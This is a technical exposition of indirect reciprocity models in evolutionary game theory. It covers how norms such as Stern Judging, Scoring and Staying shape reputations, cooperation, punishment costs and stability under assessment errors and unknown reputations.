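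If every verdict is certain, each of the two probabilities is zero or one, and both must be one. *Indirect reciprocity with stochastic and dual reputation updates* (Murase and Hilbe, 2023) also allows probabilistic verdicts. Suppose observers excuse a justified refusal and forgive a bad donor who helps someone good, each with probability 0.6. These probabilities sum to 1.2, so everyone still ends up good if there are no errors. But once few bad labels remain, their number takes 3.5 donations per player to halve, compared with 0.7 under the leading eight.

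Murase and Hilbe also let an interaction change the recipient's label. The donor's and recipient's chances of a good label, added across the two pairings of players with unequal labels, must then total more than two. An earlier version of the paper, *Indirect reciprocity with stochastic rules*, contains 128 norms under which a good donor who refuses a bad recipient becomes bad, yet the population still returns to an all-good state. The refused recipient becomes good, so the number of bad players stays the same, and the donor can become good again by helping a good player.

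Murase and Hilbe argue that a stable, fully cooperative norm must give all players the same label when errors vanish, and theorists call that label good. If a population contained both good and bad players, full cooperation would require helping everyone regardless of label. Labels would then have no consequences, and defectors would do better than everyone else.

The all-good conditions still do not single out the leading eight. If only the donor's label can change and verdicts are deterministic, Murase and Hilbe find sixteen more norms, the "secondary sixteen", that can be stable and fully cooperative when errors are rare. These norms require the benefit of help to be more than twice its cost, whereas the leading eight only require it to exceed the cost. Under the secondary sixteen, a bad donor should refuse to help even a good recipient, and becomes good by refusing.

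With e1 = 0 and e2 = 0.05, twelve of the secondary sixteen have a stationary share of 0.95 and four have 0.9475, the same two values found among the leading eight. With both error rates at 0.05, the twelve reach about 0.912, slightly more than any of the leading eight, because a bad donor can regain a good reputation by refusing to help, and a refusal cannot fail. A higher share of good players therefore does not necessarily mean that more people receive help.

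### Recovery when nearly everyone is bad

L7 and L8 differ more clearly from the other six when most players are bad. Without errors, P_GG, P_GB and P_BG are all one under L7, and P_BB is zero. The rate equation becomes

dg/dt = g(1 − g)

This is the equation for logistic growth, which also describes how a rumour spreads through a population. Here good standing spreads. A bad donor can recover only by helping someone good, so when good players are scarce, few bad donors get the chance. Each recovery adds a good recipient whom other bad donors can help. The solution is

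g(t) = g(0) / (g(0) + (1 − g(0))e^(−t))

If 1% of players are good at the start, half are good after 4.6 donations per player and 99% after 9.2. Under L6, a bad donor also becomes good by refusing a bad recipient, so dg/dt = 1 − g. The same population then reaches 50% after 0.7 donations per player and 99% after 4.6.

If nobody is good, an error-free population under L7 stays that way, because bad players have no good recipients to help and so cannot recover. Assessment errors start the recovery by labelling some bad donors good. With e2 = 0.05, the good share takes 3.3 donations per player to rise from zero to 50% under L7, compared with 0.75 under L6. With e2 = 0.001, L7 takes 6.9, because the first good recipients appear later when errors are rarer.

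Such a collapse is unlikely in a large population that already follows L7, so the slow recovery matters mainly after a shock or when a community first adopts the norm.

### Two versions of Staying

L7 and the Staying norm of the earlier sections share a name because both let a donor who meets a bad recipient keep the old label, but they treat errors differently.

Morsky and colleagues write Staying as "no update", which leaves no room for assessment errors when the recipient is bad. A good donor then stays good with certainty and a bad donor stays bad with certainty, which means P_GB = 1 and P_BB = 0. When the recipient is good, discriminators get a good label with probability ε as usual. The quadratic becomes

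dg/dt = g(ε − g)

Glynatsi and colleagues write L7 as "keep the old label, subject to error". Observers assign a label after every interaction, and with probability e2 a donor who should keep the old one gets the opposite. With e1 = 0, this gives

dg/dt = e2 + (1 − 4e2)g − (1 − 2e2)g²

When e2 = 0.05, the stationary share of players judged good is 0.95 under "no update" and 0.9475 under L7. Adding execution errors of 0.05 lowers these shares to 0.905 and 0.901.

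The two equations differ more when nobody is good. Under "no update", g = 0 is a stationary state even when e2 is positive. The uniqueness argument requires dg/dt to be positive at g = 0, but here it is zero because assessment errors cannot occur between two bad players. Morsky and colleagues show that this state is unstable, so the share approaches ε from any positive starting value. Under L7, errors create new good players, so the population always recovers.

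This difference hardly matters in a finite population unless everyone is bad at the start. Under "no update", a player's label can change only when the player meets a good recipient. If chance leaves only one good player, that player has no good recipient to meet and cannot become bad, so the number of good players never falls to zero.

"No update" suits observers who abstain from judging, as Sasaki and colleagues proposed, while L7 suits observers who assign a label after every interaction and sometimes assign the wrong one. If observers misread actions but never assign the wrong label, both versions give the same equation, because neither depends on the donor's action when the recipient is bad.

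### What the uniqueness argument leaves out

The argument for a single stationary share requires that everyone follows the same action rule and that labels are public, because only then does one number, g, describe the state of the population. If some players always help and others never do, each type has its own share of good players, and these shares affect each other. If observers disagree, the model also has to track how much they agree. Showing that a curve crosses zero once is not enough to determine how such systems behave, so Morsky and colleagues needed a separate proof of convergence for the five standard norms.

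Their proof does not cover third-order norms in general. They cite unpublished research, without describing an example, that reputations under such norms can be bistable, meaning that the population settles at one of two stable states depending on where it starts. This cannot happen in a population with one strategy and public labels, because two stable states would need an unstable one between them, and the quadratic that determines these states has at most two isolated roots. The obvious candidates for an example are populations with several strategies or private opinions.

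The 2004 search has a similar limitation. Ohtsuki and Iwasa later acknowledged in *Global analyses of evolutionary dynamics and exhaustive search for social norms* that it tested whether a population with a single strategy was stable, but did not examine populations in which several strategies coexist. The values of g* in the table above therefore apply only once everyone has adopted one of the leading eight, not while a norm is still competing with other strategies.

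## From the share of good players to cooperation and payoff

The stationary share of good players, g*, describes players' opinions of each other, but how much they help each other also depends on the action rule. Among discriminators, g* directly determines the cooperation rate. When donors ignore labels, g* may be unrelated to how they behave.

### Cooperation among discriminators

A discriminator tries to help whenever the recipient is good, which has probability g*, and succeeds with probability 1 − e1. The probability that a random donor helps is therefore

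cooperation rate = (1 − e1)g*

With both error rates at 0.05, the cooperation rate is 0.864 under Stern Judging and Simple Standing and 0.328 under Scoring and Shunning. *Evolution of social norms for moral judgment* (Kessinger, Tarnita and Plotkin, 2022) uses the same formula, but a sign error in an intermediate step affects its worked example. For error rates of 0.02 under Stern Judging, the paper reports that about 93% of players are good and 91% of donors help. Its final formula, which is correct, gives 96% and 94%.

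When errors are rare, the cooperation rate under Stern Judging is roughly 1 − 2e1 − e2, where e1 is the execution error rate and e2 is the assessment error rate. An execution error lowers cooperation twice as much as an assessment error because the recipient goes without help and the donor also gets a bad label, which leads to the donor being refused help about once. An assessment error causes only the bad label and the refusal that follows.

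Each act of help costs one player c and gives another b, so it adds b − c to the population's total payoff, whoever the two players are. If payoffs are counted per turn as donor and turn as recipient, then

average payoff = (b − c) × cooperation rate

as Glynatsi and colleagues also find for any population in which everyone follows the same norm. With b = 3 and c = 1, the average payoff is 1.73 under Stern Judging and 0.66 under Scoring, compared with 2 if everyone always helped.

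Assessment errors raise the share of good players under Scoring, so they also raise the average payoff, at least as long as nobody changes strategy. With e1 fixed at 0.05, increasing e2 from 0.01 to 0.10 raises the payoff of a population of discriminators from 0.28 to 0.79.

### Donors who consider their own label

Under a third-order norm, the action rule may depend on both labels. Let χ_XY be 1 if a donor with label X should help a recipient with label Y, and 0 otherwise. Adding up the four pairings, as Glynatsi and colleagues do, and allowing for execution errors gives

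cooperation rate = (1 − e1)[g²χ_GG + g(1 − g)(χ_GB + χ_BG) + (1 − g)²χ_BB]

with g at its stationary value. Under L3 to L8, both good and bad donors help good recipients and nobody helps bad ones, so the bracket reduces to g. Under L1 and L2, bad donors also help bad recipients, and the bracket becomes

g² + g(1 − g) + (1 − g)² = g + (1 − g)²

With e1 = 0 and e2 = 0.05, this raises the cooperation rate from 0.95 to 0.9525. Under the secondary sixteen, bad donors refuse good recipients, which instead removes the term g(1 − g) from the cooperation rate. The table compares these norms when both error rates are 0.05.

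| Norms | Whom bad donors help | g* | Cooperation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1, L2 | everyone | 0.909 | 0.871 |
| L3 to L6 | good recipients | 0.909 | 0.864 |
| L7, L8 | good recipients | 0.901 | 0.856 |
| Secondary sixteen | nobody, or only bad recipients | 0.905–0.913 | 0.778–0.798 |

L1 and L2 have a slightly lower share of good players than L3 to L6 (0.9087 compared with 0.9091) but more cooperation. Some of the secondary sixteen have the highest shares in the table, but all sixteen produce less cooperation than any of the leading eight.

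### Good reputations without cooperation

The differences are much larger when donors ignore labels. The next table gives the stationary share of good players for three populations, again with both error rates at 0.05. Unconditional defectors never help, and unconditional cooperators help 95% of the time because they sometimes fail to help.

| Norm | g* if everyone defects | g* if everyone cooperates | g* among discriminators | Discriminators' cooperation rate |
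|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring | 0.05 | 0.905 | 0.345 | 0.328 |
| Shunning | 0.05 | 0.345 | 0.345 | 0.328 |
| Simple Standing | 0.50 | 0.909 | 0.909 | 0.864 |
| Stern Judging | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.909 | 0.864 |
| Staying ("no update") | 0.05 | 0.905 | 0.905 | 0.860 |

Under Stern Judging, exactly half of the players are good whether nobody helps or everybody does. When nobody helps, each donor gets the opposite label to the recipient's, apart from errors, because refusing a good recipient is judged bad and refusing a bad one is judged good. Whichever label is more common therefore becomes less common, until the share of good players settles at one half.

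Cooperators become good when they help a good recipient and bad when they help a bad one, so apart from errors they take on the recipient's label, as discriminators do under Scoring. Here errors reverse either label with the same probability, so the share slowly moves towards one half.

The share of good players has the same stationary value in both populations but fluctuates more among cooperators, where copying allows chance deviations to persist. With 100 players, its standard deviation is about 0.11 among cooperators and 0.04 among defectors.

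Simple Standing differs from Stern Judging only when someone helps a bad recipient. Defectors never help, so half of them are good under Simple Standing too. Sasaki and colleagues point out that these good defectors can exploit discriminators. A discriminator who joined a population of defectors would try to help half of the people she met, and none of them would ever help her.

Under Shunning, cooperators help everyone, but about two thirds of them are judged bad, because anyone who meets a bad recipient is also judged bad unless an observer makes a mistake.

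A low share of good players can even go with a high level of cooperation among players who do pay attention to labels. Suppose that everyone helps only bad recipients and judges by Stern Judging. Donors then nearly always become bad, by refusing a good recipient or by helping a bad one. The share of good players settles at 0.091, and the cooperation rate is

(1 − e1)(1 − g*) = 0.95 × 0.909 = 0.864

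exactly as among ordinary discriminators. The two populations behave identically, but have exchanged the words "good" and "bad". Murase (2024), in *Costly punishment sustains indirect reciprocity under low defection detectability*, leaves out action rules of this kind because swapping the labels turns them into the usual ones.

For most norms, g* is therefore informative about cooperation only if donors use labels to decide whether to help, as discriminators do. In a population with a fraction x of cooperators and z of discriminators, the probability that a donor intends to help is x + gz, according to *Indirect reciprocity with Bayesian reasoning and biases*. The share of good players, g, affects this probability only through the discriminators, so if there are none, changes in labels have no effect on behaviour.

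Scoring is an exception, because observers judge only the action. Donors who help become good with probability 1 − e2, and donors who refuse become good with probability e2, so

g* = e2 + (1 − 2e2) × cooperation rate

If 5% of labels are wrong and 50% of players are good under Scoring, donors must be helping half the time, whatever their mixture of strategies. Under Stern Judging, the same 50% could occur with no help at all or with nearly universal help.

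### Social resolution

In their study of costly punishment, Ohtsuki and colleagues use the social resolution, q = 1 − 2e2, to compare action rules at different levels of accuracy. They assume that donors always carry out their intentions, so e1 = 0. Among discriminators under Stern Judging or Simple Standing, the share of good players is then

g* = 1 − e2 = (1 + q)/2

One can think of observers as assigning the prescribed label with probability q and otherwise tossing a coin. Half of the coin tosses produce a good label, which gives q + (1 − q)/2. With no execution errors, the cooperation rate is also (1 + q)/2, and the average payoff is

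(b − c)(1 + q)/2

Kim and Murase confirm that these are the highest values that any stable second-order norm can achieve without punishment. At q = 0.9, discriminators get 95% of the payoff of full cooperation. At q = 0 the formula still gives 50%, because discriminators would help a random half of the population. This would not last, because discriminators can resist defectors only if q exceeds c/b.

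Stability does not ensure high cooperation. In Murase's analysis, discriminators are stable under Shunning whenever q exceeds c/b, but they cooperate only half the time, no matter how rare assessment errors are. Ohtsuki and colleagues exclude Shunning because they consider only norms that achieve full cooperation when there are no errors. Glynatsi and colleagues conclude that stable norms can support any level of cooperation if observers can give probabilistic verdicts. The stability of discriminators depends on how much a donor's action changes the probability of a good label, while g* depends on how high that probability is.

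Simple Standing and Stern Judging also no longer perform equally well if observers sometimes mistake defection for cooperation. If e2 = 0.05 and half of all refusals look like help, the cooperation rate stays at 0.95 under Simple Standing but falls to 0.909 under Stern Judging, according to Murase's formulas. Discriminators who refuse a bad recipient may appear to have helped, which observers condemn under Stern Judging but accept under Simple Standing.

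### The cost of punishing bad recipients

So far, a bad recipient has at worst received no help. The 2009 model adds a third option, costly punishment, in which the donor loses α to impose a loss of β on the recipient. Ohtsuki and colleagues combined each of the 64 second-order assessment rules for three actions with nine action rules. Only two action rules could sustain cooperation: help good recipients and refuse bad ones, or help good recipients and punish bad ones.

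For the second rule to be stable, donors must become good by punishing a bad recipient and bad by merely refusing to help one. Those who follow the rule then get a good label with probability 1 − e2 whomever they meet, so the share of good players is still (1 + q)/2. The cooperation rate is unchanged too, but each meeting with a bad recipient now costs the two players α + β between them. The average payoff becomes

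(b − c)(1 + q)/2 − (α + β)(1 − q)/2

The second term grows with the share of bad players, (1 − q)/2. Nearly everyone in such a population intends to behave well, so most of the players who are punished are victims of assessment errors.

Punishment does strengthen the incentive to keep a good reputation, because a bad player loses b + β instead of b. The punishing rule is stable when q exceeds both c/(b + β) and α/(b + β). This can hold at values of q too low for refusal to be stable, although general defection is always stable as well.

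Ohtsuki and colleagues give an example with b = 2, c = 1, α = 1/2 and β = 2. Refusing help is stable for q > 1/2 and gives an average payoff of (1 + q)/2. Punishment is stable for q > 1/4, and its payoff is

(1 + q)/2 − 2.5(1 − q)/2 = 1.75q − 0.75

If everyone defects, the payoff is zero, so punishment is better only if q > 0.75/1.75 = 3/7. The table gives the payoffs at five levels of accuracy.

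| q | e2 | g* if everyone follows either rule | Payoff with refusal | Payoff with punishment | Most efficient stable rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.825 | refuse the bad |
| 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.30 | refuse the bad |
| 0.45 | 0.275 | 0.725 | not stable | 0.04 | punish the bad |
| 0.35 | 0.325 | 0.675 | not stable | −0.14 | defect against everyone |
| 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 | not stable | not stable | defect against everyone |

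Punishment is the most efficient rule only for q between 3/7 and 1/2, where observers assign the wrong label between 25% and 28.6% of the time. Even in that range, its payoff is at most 0.125, whereas refusal yields 0.75 as soon as q is high enough to make refusal stable.

Between q = 1/4 and q = 3/7, a punishing population is stable but would be better off if nobody helped or punished anyone. At q = 0.35, donors help more than two thirds of the time, but the average payoff is still negative. The level of cooperation no longer determines the payoff once players can also harm each other. In this example, the gains from help exceed the losses from punishment only if more than 5/7 of players are good.

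Harsher punishment makes cooperation stable at lower values of q, but it also makes every mistaken punishment more harmful. If β rises from 2 to 5/2, punishment yields a higher payoff than general defection only for q > 1/2. Refusing help is already stable there and yields a higher payoff than punishment, so there is no longer any range in which punishment is most efficient.

A population may nevertheless remain at an inefficient equilibrium for a long time. Ohtsuki and colleagues therefore simulated two groups, one whose norm supports refusal and one whose norm supports punishment, and let people move to the group with higher payoffs. The more efficient norm quickly took over. Without such comparisons between groups, nothing in the model would lead a punishing population to stop punishing.

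### Errors that leave few people to punish

The 2009 result depends on the kind of error. Assessment errors make cooperation harder to sustain and also give some players a bad reputation, for which others then punish them. Some other errors have only the first effect.

Murase adds the possibility that observers mistake defection for cooperation, so that they recognize a defection only with probability ξ. Refusing help is then stable only if qξ exceeds c/b, because defection is less risky when it often goes unnoticed. However, people who help the good and punish the bad never defect, so this error does not affect their labels, and the share of good players stays at (1 + q)/2.

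With the payoffs from the example and e2 = 0.05, refusal requires observers to recognize at least 56% of defections, while punishment requires only 28%. Between these values, punishment is the most efficient stable rule, with an average payoff of 0.825. The case for punishment is therefore much stronger here than in the original model.

Kim and Murase find a similar advantage in their model with unknown labels. If other errors are very rare, nearly everyone is good and hardly anyone is punished. With the same payoffs, refusal is stable if people know the recipient's label more than half the time, while punishment is stable if they know it more than a quarter of the time. The average payoff is close to 1 in both cases.

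Execution errors make punishment as wasteful as assessment errors do. If they are the only common errors, the share of good players is 1/(1 + e1). In the example, punishment then pays more than general defection only if e1 is below 2/7. Refusing help is stable for any e1 below 1/2 and always pays more than punishment, so punishment is not the best choice at any error rate. Kim and Murase conclude that punishment works well only if people rarely have to carry it out.

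Sasaki and Uchida (2026) give a different argument for punishment in *Integrated strong reciprocity enables productive punishment and protective defection*. Their conditional players help anyone after receiving help themselves. Otherwise they help good recipients and punish bad ones. These players can coexist with unconditional defectors in a stable mixture. Without punishment, they make up (b − 2c)/(b − c) of the mixture, which is half the population for b = 3 and c = 1. Punishment raises this fraction and so the amount of help. It also raises the average payoff if b/c is high enough and punishment does enough harm relative to its cost.

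In the 2009 model punishment cannot have this effect, because everyone already follows the same rule and there are no defectors to displace. But Sasaki and Uchida leave out assessment errors, which cause all of the payoff loss from punishment in the 2009 model. They list random errors as an extension still to be studied, so it remains open how much of the gain would remain if people sometimes punished the wrong person.

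## What a good reputation is worth and when cooperation lasts

The cooperation rates calculated so far will last only if players have a reason to keep following the rule. A donor who helps loses c immediately and gains only a better chance of a good label. Whether helping is worthwhile depends on how much more a good player can expect to earn than a bad one. Glynatsi and colleagues calculate this difference for any third-order norm with public labels and use it to determine which norms are stable.

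### The payoff gap between a good and a bad player

V is the difference in total future payoff between a good player and a bad player who follow the same norm in a population where the share of good players is at its stationary value g*. In each round they play, each is equally likely to be the donor or the recipient.

As a recipient, the good player keeps the good label and gets help more often than the bad one, by

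h = g*(χ_GG − χ_GB) + (1 − g*)(χ_BG − χ_BB)

where, as before, χ_XY is 1 if a donor with label X should help a recipient with label Y. As a donor, the good player may also have to give help more often, by

k = g*(χ_GG − χ_BG) + (1 − g*)(χ_GB − χ_BB)

Both donors then get new labels. The old label still matters only if it affects the new one, and the good donor's chance of a good label exceeds the bad donor's by

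m = g*(P_GG − P_BG) + (1 − g*)(P_GB − P_BB)

The gap is therefore

V = ½(bh + V) + ½(−ck + mV)

and solving for V gives

V = (bh − ck) / (1 − m)

Each player's total payoff grows without limit, but the difference between the totals stays finite because the old labels eventually stop affecting payoffs. The calculation therefore works without discounting future payoffs, unlike the method in the 2009 study of punishment.

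Among discriminators under a second-order norm, good players always get help and bad players never do, so h = 1. The donor's own label affects neither the action nor the verdict, so k and m are zero, and

V = b

In Murase's intuitive explanation, a good label is worth the benefit of being helped once because its holder is a recipient about once before the label changes. Execution errors reduce this value to (1 − e1)b, because some help fails. With b = 3 and e1 = 0.05, a good label is worth 2.85.

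This result does not depend on g*, the share of good players. A good label is worth the same under Stern Judging, where 91% of players have one, as under Scoring, where 34.5% do. For most third-order norms, V does depend on g*, because the donor's old label affects what happens when the donor meets a bad recipient, and g* determines how often that happens.

### The condition for stability

Let λ_XY be the amount by which helping, rather than refusing, raises the chance of a good label for a donor with label X who meets a recipient with label Y. Helping then brings a future gain of λ_XY V and costs c. Glynatsi and colleagues prove that a norm is evolutionarily stable if and only if, in all four pairings,

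- λ_XY V > c where the rule tells the donor to help
- λ_XY V < c where the rule tells the donor to refuse

With execution errors, λ_XY compares intending to help with intending to refuse. The expected cost of intending to help becomes (1 − e1)c, because donors incur the cost c only when the help goes through.

The simplest cases are populations that ignore labels, where a good label brings no extra help and V = 0. If everybody defects, refusing to help is the better choice in every pairing, so general defection is stable under any assessment rule. If everybody cooperates, donors lose c by helping and gain nothing from it, so unconditional cooperation is never stable.

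As in Ohtsuki and Iwasa's search, the condition covers only rare players with a different action rule.

### Why discriminators cannot be stable under Scoring

Scoring ignores the recipient's reputation, so helping raises the donor's chance of a good label by the same amount whether the recipient is good or bad. Discriminators would be stable only if λV were greater than c for good recipients and less than c for bad ones, which is impossible at any error rate because λV is the same for both.

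With b = 3, c = 1 and both error rates at 0.05, λV is 0.855 × 2.85 = 2.44, which exceeds the expected cost of 0.95, so donors should help bad recipients too. A single unconditional cooperator among discriminators is good 90.5% of the time and earns 1.63 for each pair of turns, one as donor and one as recipient. Discriminators earn 0.66, and a single defector earns 0.14. Under Scoring, discriminators can therefore keep out defectors but not unconditional cooperators.

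Scoring does work if players cannot switch to unconditional cooperation, the one strategy that undermines it when c is small. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, simulated Scoring with players who learn from their own payoffs by trial and error. The players always refused bad recipients and learned only whether to help good ones. With unconditional cooperation excluded in this way, discrimination was stable if γq_k > c/b, where γ is the weight players give to the next round's payoff relative to the present one and q_k is the chance that they know the recipient's label.

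### Equalizer norms

If observers adjust their verdicts so that λ_XY V equals c in every pairing, helping and refusing yield the same payoff, and a rare player does as well as everyone else whatever that player does. Glynatsi and colleagues call such norms equalizers, by analogy with strategies in the repeated prisoner's dilemma that let one player fix the other's payoff.

The best-known example is Generous Scoring, which Laura Schmid and colleagues introduced in 2021. Observers approve of all help, as under ordinary Scoring, but they also forgive a refusal with probability

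1 − c / [(1 − 2e2)b]

With b = 3, c = 1 and e2 = 0.05, this is 0.63. Without execution errors, a donor gets a good label with probability 0.95 after helping and 0.617 after refusing. The difference is one third, and multiplying it by V = 3 gives 1, which equals the cost of helping.

In a population of discriminators, the stationary share is then

g* = 1 − e2 / (1 − c/b)

or 0.925 in the example, compared with 0.5 under ordinary Scoring. Forgiveness interrupts the chain of bad labels that refusals would otherwise cause. The discriminators earn 2 × 0.925 = 1.85. A lone cooperator is good 95% of the time and earns 3 × 0.95 − 1 = 1.85, while a lone defector is good 61.7% of the time and earns 3 × 0.617 = 1.85.

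Glynatsi and colleagues also describe a stricter equalizer, Cautious Scoring. Observers judge donors who meet a good recipient as they do under Generous Scoring. If the recipient is bad, they always condemn refusal and approve of help only with probability c/[(1 − 2e2)b], which is 0.37 here. Players are again indifferent between helping and refusing, but only half of the discriminators are good, and everyone earns 1.

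Equalizers are not evolutionarily stable, because nothing stops other strategies from drifting in. They also require observers to match their leniency exactly to the costs and benefits. Defectors earn more than discriminators if observers forgive slightly too often, and unconditional cooperators earn more than discriminators if observers forgive slightly too rarely. A community seems unlikely to keep to such an exact value, so equalizers are probably more useful as a boundary between stable and unstable norms than as a description of real ones.

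### The threshold for Simple Standing and Stern Judging

Under Simple Standing and Stern Judging, a donor always does better by refusing to help a bad recipient. Helping one costs c and does not improve the donor's label under Simple Standing, while under Stern Judging it makes a bad label more likely. Stability therefore depends only on whether donors do better by helping good recipients.

Let d be the probability that observers mistake a defection for cooperation. Intending to help a good recipient then raises the chance of a good label by

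λ = (1 − 2e2)(1 − e1)(1 − d)

Since V is (1 − e1)b and the expected cost is (1 − e1)c, the condition becomes

b/c > 1 / [(1 − 2e2)(1 − e1)(1 − d)]

With all three error rates at 0.05, the denominator is 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.812, so b/c must exceed 1.23. The threshold would be 1.11 with assessment errors alone and 1.05 with either of the other errors alone. Assessment errors matter more because they cause some people who help to be judged bad and some who refuse to be judged good.

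Glynatsi and colleagues checked the formula numerically for b = 1 and c = 0.8. For many combinations of error rates, they calculated what a rare player would earn with each of the 15 other possible action rules, and the norm was stable exactly where the formula predicted. At these payoffs, cooperation is stable up to an error rate of 0.1 if only assessment errors occur, and up to 0.2 if only one of the other two types of error occurs. The agreement confirms the algebra but is not evidence about real populations, because both calculations use the same model.

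Stern Judging has often been the most successful of the leading eight in evolutionary simulations. Glynatsi and colleagues suggest that this may be because deviants lose more under it. They set b = 1 and all three error rates to 0.1, and averaged the payoffs of the 15 alternatives. Deviants lost more under Stern Judging whether help cost 0.2 or 0.6. The norm's threshold cannot explain its success, since Simple Standing has the same one.

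Simple Standing and Stern Judging differ in how they treat deviants who help bad recipients. With b = 3, c = 1, e1 = e2 = 0.05 and no misread defections, discriminators earn 1.73 under both norms, and a lone defector earns 0.38 under both. A lone unconditional cooperator earns 1.64 under Simple Standing, where it loses only the cost of helping bad recipients, but 1.42 under Stern Judging, where helping them also damages its reputation. Stern Judging is therefore better at keeping out unconditional cooperators, but no better at keeping out defectors.

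### Thresholds for the rest of the leading eight

For the other six norms, the threshold depends on g*. The table gives values calculated from the formulas of Glynatsi and colleagues with e1, e2 and d all equal to 0.05. The value of a good label is calculated with b = 3 and c = 1.

| Norm | g* | Value of a good label, V | b/c must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 (Standing) | 0.911 | 2.69 | 1.249 |
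| L2 (Consistent Standing) | 0.907 | 2.67 | 1.255 |
| L3 (Simple Standing) | 0.911 | 2.85 | 1.231 |
| L4 | 0.911 | 2.86 | 1.226 |
| L5 | 0.907 | 2.84 | 1.236 |
| L6 (Stern Judging) | 0.907 | 2.85 | 1.231 |
| L7 (Staying) | 0.903 | 3.12 | 1.124 |
| L8 (Judging) | 0.898 | 3.12 | 1.124 |

L7 and L8 have both the lowest shares of good players and the lowest thresholds because a bad donor who meets a bad recipient stays bad. A bad label therefore lasts longer, which makes a good one more valuable. Under L1 and L2, bad players still get help from other bad players, so a bad label is less of a disadvantage.

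L7 has the widest stable region of all eight norms in the numerical results. Its lead over L8 in the table is tiny, but its advantage over Stern Judging grows with the error rate. If observers assign the wrong label 20% of the time and make no other errors, L7 is stable only if b/c exceeds 1.43, compared with 1.67 for Stern Judging. When help is worth three times its cost, as in most of the examples here, all eight norms are stable by a wide margin.

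How quickly people recover from a bad label also explains some of the thresholds that apply when errors are rare. In that case, a good label is worth b under the leading eight. Under the secondary sixteen, it is worth only b − c, because bad donors regain a good label by refusing to help and so avoid the cost that a good donor would incur. This value exceeds c only if b > 2c.

The leading eight would also need b > 2c if a bad recipient became good after being refused help, as happens under some of the norms in *Indirect reciprocity with stochastic rules*. A bad player is equally likely to be a recipient or a donor in the next round. A recipient loses b and becomes good again, while a donor becomes good again without losing anything, so a bad label reduces a player's payoff by only b/2 on average. The paper finds more generally that norms that correct mistakes quickly need a higher benefit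 from cooperation, because they also punish deliberate defectors less.

### Actions that nobody observes

Kim and Murase show that not knowing what a donor did has quite different effects from not knowing who the recipient is.

In the first model, observers see a donor's action with probability q_o, and otherwise the donor keeps the old label. Neither the stationary share nor the stability threshold depends on q_o. When q_o is lower, each action is less likely to affect the donor's reputation, but a label lasts longer, for 1/q_o donations on average, so a good one is worth b/q_o. These two effects cancel, so donors are no more tempted to defect when their actions are less likely to be seen.

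Suppose b = 3, e2 = 0.05, donors make no execution errors, and observers miss half of all actions. Helping then raises the chance of a good label by 0.45 instead of 0.9, but the label is worth 6 instead of 3. The expected gain is 2.7 either way. Kim and Murase prove that the two effects also cancel under third-order norms.

The argument holds only if players remain in the population long enough to benefit from their labels. If observers see one action in 50 and players make only 20 donations in a lifetime, a bad player is unlikely to regain a good label and so has little reason to help. Kim and Murase add that the cancellation fails under private assessment, where seeing fewer actions also makes observers agree less. However, Lee, Murase and Baek (2021), in *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity*, found that missing observations mainly affected the speed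 of convergence, even with private opinions. Their result may be more favourable because their model uses continuous reputations and considers only small departures from full cooperation.

### Recipients whose reputation is unknown

Kim and Murase call their model of unknown recipients reputation fading. If donor and observers know the recipient's label with probability q_f, and P_U is the chance that a donor gets a good label when they do not, the rate equation becomes

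dg/dt = q_f[gP_G + (1 − g)P_B] + (1 − q_f)P_U − g

and the stationary share is

g* = [(1 − q_f)P_U + q_f P_B] / [1 − q_f P_G + q_f P_B]

Full cooperation when errors are rare requires donors to help unknown recipients and to get a good label for it. But then bad players also get help whenever nobody recognizes them. A good label makes a difference only when people know it, so its value falls from b to q_f b, and nothing offsets this loss. If other errors are rare, cooperation is stable only if

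q_f b > c

The next table shows results for Stern Judging when e1 and e2 are both 0.05, observers never misread defections, and donors get a good label for helping unknown recipients and a bad one for refusing them.

| Recipients whose label is known | g* | Cooperation rate | b/c must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.909 | 0.864 | 1.17 |
| 80% | 0.908 | 0.880 | 1.46 |
| 50% | 0.907 | 0.906 | 2.34 |
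| 40% | 0.907 | 0.915 | 2.92 |

As people know fewer labels, the share of good players hardly changes and cooperation even increases, because people treat more recipients as good without knowing their labels. But with b = 3 and c = 1, the norm stops being stable once people know fewer than 39% of labels, a change that g* and the cooperation rate don't reveal.

Impatience, like an unknown label, reduces the benefit that a donor can expect from a good reputation. For the leading eight, Geng and colleagues find that if players nearly always know each other's labels, cooperation is stable when γ > c/b.

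Nakamura and Masuda introduced the model of unknown recipients in *Indirect Reciprocity under Incomplete Observation* (2011). They tested all 512 combinations of eight action rules and 64 second-order assessment rules. When donors and observers always had the same information, three norms supported stable cooperation: versions of Simple Standing, Stern Judging and Shunning in which refusing to help an unknown recipient is judged bad. In all three, donors help good and unknown recipients and refuse bad ones.

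Shunning is a surprising member of this group because it leads to so many bad labels when people know every recipient's label. But as under Scoring, bad donors can regain a good label when they meet recipients whose labels are unknown. With both error rates at 0.01, the share of good players under Shunning is 0.34 if people know every label, but 0.91 if they do not know one in five.

Nakamura and Masuda also considered donors and observers who lack information independently of each other. A discriminator may then refuse someone she knows to be bad while the observer, who does not know the recipient, condemns her for it. Helping everyone avoids this risk, so unconditional cooperators can invade if the benefit of help is too large. Under the version of Simple Standing that condemns refusing unknown recipients, the stability condition from above gives an upper limit of

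b/c < 1 / [q_f(1 − q_f)]

when errors are rare. If donors and observers each know 80% of labels, b/c must lie between 1.25 and 6.25. Observers could remove the upper limit by excusing anyone who refuses a recipient unknown to them, but this would also excuse some defectors and raise the lower limit to 1/q_f², or 1.56. Simply making help more valuable therefore does not always make discrimination more stable.

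### When punishment makes up for unknown reputations

When donors punish recipients they know to be bad, the donor loses α and the recipient loses β. A good label is then worth q_f(b + β) if errors are rare. Kim and Murase show that cooperation can be stable in this case as long as this value exceeds both c and α. Punishment is useful only if few people have bad labels by mistake.

For example, suppose b = 3, c = 1, α = 1/2, β = 2, and e1 and e2 are both 0.05. Refusal is then stable if people know at least 39% of labels, and punishment is stable if they know at least about 23%. If they know 30%, a punishing population earns an average payoff of 1.78, compared with zero if everyone defects. Punishment lowers this average by only 0.07, because 91% of players are good and people recognize the rest less than a third of the time. If people know more than 39% of labels, refusal is stable without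 these losses, so punishment is unnecessary.

Donors must still treat unknown recipients as good. Kim and Murase compare this to the legal principle "innocent until proven guilty". A community can deter defection by treating known offenders harshly, but it would lose much of the benefit of cooperation if it treated strangers the same way.

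## Populations that mix cooperators, defectors and discriminators

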